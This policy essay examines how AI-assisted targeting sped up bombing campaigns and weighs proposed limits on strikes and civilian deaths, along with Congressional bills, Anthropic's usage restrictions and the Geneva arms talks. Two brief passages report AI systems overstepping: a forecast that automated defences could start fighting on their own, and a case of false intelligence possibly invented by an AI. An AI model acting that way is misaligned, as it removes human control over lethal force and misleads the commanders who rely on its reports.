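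Commanders and governments often keep bombing even when the remaining targets have little value. In 1966 a group of scientists working for the Pentagon concluded that the bombing of North Vietnam had had no measurable effect on its ability to support the war in the South. The tonnage of bombs dropped rose by two thirds the next year. NATO likewise kept bombing rubble in Serbia. Leaders may keep going to avoid admitting failure, or because they hope that one more month will make the enemy give in. The falling value of targets is probably the weakest of these limits, since it works only if someone measures the results and is willing to act on them.

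### Whether a full target bank makes war more tempting

A government with thousands of targets ready can expect a faster and more damaging opening attack, which may lead it to expect smaller losses from going to war. Target files go out of date, so a government that expects to fight eventually also has a reason to attack while they are accurate. The most direct evidence is still the unnamed Israeli source's claim that his directorate's targets helped persuade Washington to join the attack on Iran.

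Target banks have also existed for long periods without causing wars, as Israel's bank for Lebanon did. American nuclear plans have contained large numbers of targets since the 1950s, and no president has ordered an attack on them, because the other side could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Johnson had the 1964 list of 94 targets for six months before he began sustained bombing, which followed attacks on American bases in South Vietnam. The list made it easy to start quickly, but it does not explain his decision to bomb.

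AI could also influence the decision to go to war more directly. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect governments making that decision to use software that predicts an enemy's actions or compares possible responses. They also warn that automated defences could start fighting by themselves. These are forecasts, but Erskine and Miller note that AI already contributes to the decision indirectly through intelligence analysis.

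Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, concedes that people have a terrible record of predicting wars and that software might correct for anger or groupthink. He still expects it to encourage false confidence, because it handles countable things such as equipment better than morale, luck or the meaning of success. He thinks a good system would have correctly predicted NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011, but leaders would have learned little from that prediction about the collapse of the Libyan state afterwards. A long list of targets can mislead in the same way, since it shows how much a force can destroy but not whether the enemy will give in.

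Comparing governments with and without target banks would not easily show whether the banks cause wars. Israel enlarged its bank for Iran because it already expected another war, so that expectation could explain both the bank and the attack. Records of what leaders knew and asked before they decided would be better evidence. They could show whether leaders had rejected a war when few targets were ready, then changed their minds when the list grew but the threat stayed the same.

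## Rules that could replace the lost restraint

The remaining limits on bombing may also loosen, because missile factories can expand and presidents can change their minds. A government could deliberately adopt a rule to replace the restraint that slow targeting provided, and lawyers, legislators, campaigners and an AI company have proposed several. The value of such a rule depends on whether it affects the number of strikes, who can waive it, whether outsiders can check that commanders are following it, and whether any similar rule has held in wartime.

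### Fixed limits on civilian deaths

Shereshevsky describes two ways he and Shany would tighten the proportionality rule. The law could presume a strike illegal if it relied on a decision-support system and the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. The commander would then have to justify the strike, whereas today a critic has to show that the harm was excessive. Alternatively, the law could limit strikes that rely on such systems to high-value targets.

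An invented target list shows what each change would do.

| Targets (invented figures) | Number | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and air-defence sites | 200 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Headquarters and weapons stores | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Homes of junior fighters | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| All | 1,600 | | 3,240 |

A threshold of five deaths would leave all 1,600 strikes presumptively lawful. A threshold of two would bar strikes on the 1,000 homes unless the commander could justify each one, and the expected toll would fall to 240. The effect depends almost entirely on the threshold chosen, and governments would fight hard over it.

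A high-value rule would also protect the homes, as long as "high value" excluded junior fighters. Shereshevsky concedes that the term is hard to define. An army that wanted more targets could call a junior fighter a rocket specialist, much as Israeli officers looked for half a floor they could link to Hamas.

Both versions also require someone to establish which strikes relied on the software. CENTCOM could not do that for the strike that killed al-Rawi. A rule that covered everything that passed through Maven would cover nearly the whole American campaign in Iran. Staff could evade a narrower rule by taking leads from the software and writing up the files by hand. A threshold for every strike, however the staff found the target, would avoid this problem. It would also give armies no reason to stop using software that looks for schools.

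Casualty thresholds have held for a time in war. The American cutoff value stopped strikes that commanders wanted to make. But the Pentagon raised it for parts of Iraq and Syria and later dropped it, and Israel loosened its limits within days of the October 2023 attack. In each case the military or government that the limit restrained could also change it. Under a treaty, no government could change the limit alone, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not even joined Additional Protocol I.

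### An enemy who hides among civilians

Shereshevsky says a stricter rule would succeed only if it did not encourage the defender to move its soldiers and weapons among civilians. A fixed number is easier to exploit than a vague standard. An armed group that knows the limit is five can park a launcher under a building where 20 people live. An army could keep its number secret, but then outsiders could not tell whether it was respecting the limit.

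Existing law already gives fighters a reason to stay near civilians, and Hamas fought from populated areas long before anyone proposed this change. A fixed threshold would therefore strengthen an old incentive. A presumption also allows exceptions. If the launcher under the building is about to fire on a town, the commander has a reason to exceed the number to save the people there. The objection is stronger against an absolute ban, or against a threshold so low that having almost any civilian nearby would protect a fighter.

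### Limits on how staffs check targets

Governments could adopt other rules without changing any treaty, by writing them into military orders or domestic law.

| Rule | What sets the maximum | How a command could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Reviewers' hours divided by time per check | Add reviewers, or leave files open on the screen |
| Cap on targets per reviewer | Number of reviewers times the cap | Add reviewers |
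| Expiry date for target data | Re-checks per day times the days a file stays valid | Renew files without looking |
| Running limit on civilian harm | Deaths allowed divided by deaths per strike | Underestimate the deaths, or raise the limit |
| Pause and audit after grave harm | Days lost to the pause | Deny the harm, or switch to other software |

A minimum review time would end 20-second checks, but it would reduce the number of strikes less than one might expect. At half an hour each, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, so a force with 21 reviewers on duty around the clock could finish in a day. Israel's 200 analysts, working twelve-hour shifts, would have needed about eight days to spend half an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names. A cap of 16 targets per reviewer in an eight-hour shift has the same effect. Both rules would restrain a force most at the start of a war, before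 it could train more reviewers.

Expiry dates work in peacetime, when nobody can plead urgency. Suppose a file lapses after 90 days unless an analyst checks it again. A command with 20 analysts, each of whom can re-check two files a day, can keep

$20 \times 2 \times 90 = 3{,}600$

targets ready. To keep more, it must hire more people or automate the work. The rule therefore limits the size of the target bank, and with it the size of an opening attack. It might also have saved the school in Minab, if the analyst had compared new images with old ones. An inspector could test compliance by drawing files at random and looking at the dates and the images. The weakness is the waiver. The American age limit for images already allowed one, and senior officials reportedly ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the war on Iran.

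### A running limit on civilian harm

None of these rules stops a force from killing thousands of civilians through lawful strikes that each kill only a few. A running limit on total civilian deaths would prevent this. Before a campaign, the government sets the number of civilian deaths it is prepared to cause and promises to stop when the total reaches that number and decide again whether to continue.

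Suppose the limit for the invented list is 300. Each strike must still pass the ordinary legal test. The commander attacks the launchers, air-defence sites, headquarters and weapons stores first, which uses up 240. The remaining 60 are enough for

$\frac{300 - 240}{3} = 20$

strikes on junior fighters' homes. He makes 620 strikes, while a threshold of five deaths per strike would have let him make all 1,600.

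If better software finds another 1,000 junior fighters at home, the threshold of five allows 2,600 strikes, and the expected toll rises to 6,240. Under the running limit, the force still makes 620 strikes, with an expected toll of 300. The running limit keeps civilian deaths from rising when the force finds more targets, a restraint that slow targeting used to provide by accident.

The limit would also affect which attacks commanders choose. One strike on a home uses as much of the allowance as six on weapons stores. If staffs could attack the same fighters on an open road at an expected 0.5 deaths each, the last 60 expected deaths in the allowance would cover 120 fighters instead of 20. But the rule would not protect enemy soldiers, since a thousand attacks on troops in empty desert would use none of the allowance. It therefore answers only part of Shany and Shereshevsky's worry.

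If the staff counts deaths using only its own estimates, it can stay under the limit by lowering those estimates, so investigators would have to check a random sample of strikes during the campaign. Suppose the limit is 300 deaths and the staff has counted 100 after ten days, but the sample suggests the real toll is 200. The force then has 100 deaths left under the limit, and it must double its estimates for future strikes. If the staff had expected one death for every two attacks on weapons stores, it must now expect one per attack, which leaves room for 100 more attacks instead of 400.

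A president or prime minister could raise the limit at any time or set it absurdly high from the start, and commanders might come to see 300 deaths as a number they are entitled to cause. Even so, somebody would have to decide to set the limit and later to raise it, and if the government had to publish both figures, voters and legislators could object. No army seems to have fought under such a limit. The closest success is the 1973 law that ended American bombing in Cambodia. It set a deadline instead of a maximum death toll, and it held because Congress controlled the money and the president could not waive the deadline on his own.

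### A pause after grave harm

In Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would suspend the system in comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would publicly explain the system's role. He borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features when a service has failed too often. The Red Cross has made a milder recommendation, that militaries re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

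Leaders have ordered pauses like this before. NATO stopped bombing targets in Belgrade for two weeks after it hit the Chinese embassy, and American generals nearly stopped attacks in Baghdad after the bunker deaths in 1991. No rule set in advance required them to do this, and they decided when to resume. The published totals show no sign of a pause after the strike on Minab.

If the United States had stopped all its strikes on Iran for the next 12 days, it would have delayed about 5,000 strikes. Hudson's rule is narrower and would probably have delayed far fewer, because staffs could have kept attacking targets whose files were already finished. Most of the delayed strikes might still have taken place later. The audit could bring a larger benefit, because reviewers who learned that an old database entry had pointed to a school could search the rest of the target bank for similar entries before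 the bombing resumed.

The Pentagon cannot decide when the evidence is credible, because it reportedly held back its own report on Minab. An inspector general or an outside panel would need the power to start the pause. An enemy might invent or stage atrocities to trigger a pause, so the inspector general or panel would need enough access to reject false claims quickly.

### The offices that used to count

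Several of these rules depend on people whose job is to study civilian deaths, and the Pentagon had begun to employ them. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the policies and tools that the Pentagon developed from 2021, called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. The staff helped commanders understand where civilians were and what an attack might do to them, assessed reported deaths, and passed on the lessons to later operations. A separate centre, which Congress required by law, developed training and doctrine.

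These offices advised commanders and had no veto, so they could reduce the harm from each strike more easily than the number of strikes. But they also kept records and looked for patterns. Without that work, nobody can enforce a running limit or notice that a staff's estimates are always too low.

The Trump administration began cutting the civilian-protection programme in early 2025. It also tried to close the training centre, but needed Congress to repeal the requirement for it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme. They also wrote that the American military had since killed hundreds of noncombatants, and that the reaction might lead to a partial restoration.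 Turse (2026) found in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

Most of the policies survive on paper, but a legal duty to have a civilian-protection office evidently does not guarantee that it is staffed. *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts to Protect* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general described the civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive". In July ten Democratic lawmakers warned Hegseth that the cuts might be illegal.

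### What Congress and outside experts asked for

In September 2026 three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to reported AI failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they cited the use of outdated geographical data in the Minab strike. They also cited a military interdiction that commanders called off after false information, possibly invented by an AI system, had entered intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific. The senators relied on public reports for both cases, and inspectors with access could check whether those reports were right.

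In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed what legislators should ask officials about AI in targeting and protections for civilians. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, called for firm rules in the annual defence bill, the most likely place for them. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers usually vote on a compromise in December or January.

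According to Just Security's analysis, the Senate version would require commanders to be able to supervise, interrupt and understand any AI they use in targeting. It would also require the Pentagon to sort its systems into two tiers by how much human judgement each needs, train operators to question and override them, and keep a central record of failures. The House version would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that recommends attacks or materially influences them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

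Neither bill limits the number of strikes or the pace of a campaign, nor did the earlier Senate proposals. Just Security notes that the American military tends to resist any such limit. The bills rely on human judgement but don't state how much time or information a person needs to exercise it. A headquarters could comply by giving a trained officer the power to say no and only 86 seconds to use it.

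Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would let the defense secretary waive a ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, provided that the system made errors no more often than a trained person. This condition doesn't account for the number of targets. Suppose people misidentify 2 percent of 100 targets a day, and a machine misidentifies 1 percent of 1,000. The machine meets the condition, but mistakes rise from two to ten a day. The Senate's defense bill keeps the ban and drops the waiver.

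Some of the other proposals would help outsiders see more. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions and would make an office for civilian harm a legal requirement. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require the military to name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and to test its systems among realistic numbers of civilians. But most of the reporting rules concern technical failures. If the software works perfectly and a commander lawfully kills three of the target's neighbours, few of these bills would require anyone to record their deaths.

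### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can also restrict what a military does with its product. Anthropic, whose model Claude became part of Maven in 2024, loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion.

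In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war on Iran began. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered it removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, holding that it had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he had skipped the notice Congress requires, and that the ruling conflicted with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit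 Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have reduced the number of strikes on Iran. Both allowed the military to use Claude to sort intelligence and rank targets for a person to approve, which the military did at the start of the war. The ban on autonomous warfare could matter more in future. If an army let machines approve their own targets, verification and approval would no longer limit the number of strikes. A supplier that refused to take part would help to keep those two restraints in place.

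A single company can withhold a capability from the military only while the military has no other supplier. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir replaced it. When Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI. In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief said that xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. A company would also struggle to enforce a limit on volume, such as a maximum number of targets a day, because it cannot freely inspect classified operations.

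### The talks in Geneva

The main international negotiations concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. The members met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting such rules or being open to negotiating them.

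The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) reconstructs the last night of the talks. The draft began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning, it was a mandate to "negotiate" an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold wants a treaty and writes as a critic, but Jurist reports the same result.

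Government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry and its ambassador, who chaired the meeting, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

Even the original mandate would have done little to limit the number of strikes. In Gaza and Iran, people formally approved the targets that software suggested, so those systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A treaty requiring human control might keep a person in the process without limiting how many targets that person could approve.

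A separate UN process does cover decision-support systems. In December 2024 the General Assembly took up AI in the military domain as a whole and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. States can use this process to discuss pace and scale, but it gives them no mandate to write rules on either.

### Whether delay costs lives

Many officers would object to most of these proposals. A half-hour review is too slow to stop a launcher that will fire in ten minutes, and the people in the town it is aimed at would suffer for the delay. An army that slows itself down may also lose to one that does not, or win later with more dead on both sides. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped to plan the 1991 air campaign, doubts that counter-insurgency methods would be much use in a war with China, which would be far larger and faster. The Pentagon insisted in its civilian-harm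 plan that the plan's methods would scale up to such a war, but nobody has tested that.

The objection is strong against a minimum review time for every target but weak against expiry dates, which take no time on the day of an attack if the staff has done the work beforehand. A government could exempt urgent targets from the review time and keep it for planned ones. In Iran, the review time would still have covered more than 8,000 of the 13,000 American targets, since staffs had time to plan those attacks. Against the Islamic State, it would have covered only about 15 percent of strikes. Commanders could also relabel planned targets as urgent, so inspectors would have to compare the label with the date the file was opened.

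A running limit would not delay any strike until the total came near it. In a war between armies in open country, the total might never get that high, because few civilians would be nearby. In a city, an army could reach the limit while it was still losing. Its government would then raise the limit, and if a treaty forbade that, it would probably break the treaty. Britain's 1942 rules for bombing occupied countries lasted about three months before the War Cabinet made an exception for the French submarine ports.

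Nothing in Iran so far supports the claim that faster bombing shortens wars. Speed is clearly valuable against a launcher about to fire, but much less so against a junior fighter asleep at home, whom the army could attack on a road next week.

Rivals could not easily trust each other to keep a rule on review times, because neither can see how long the other's officers spend reviewing each target. They could compare death tolls more easily, since groups such as Airwars can investigate strikes without either army's permission.
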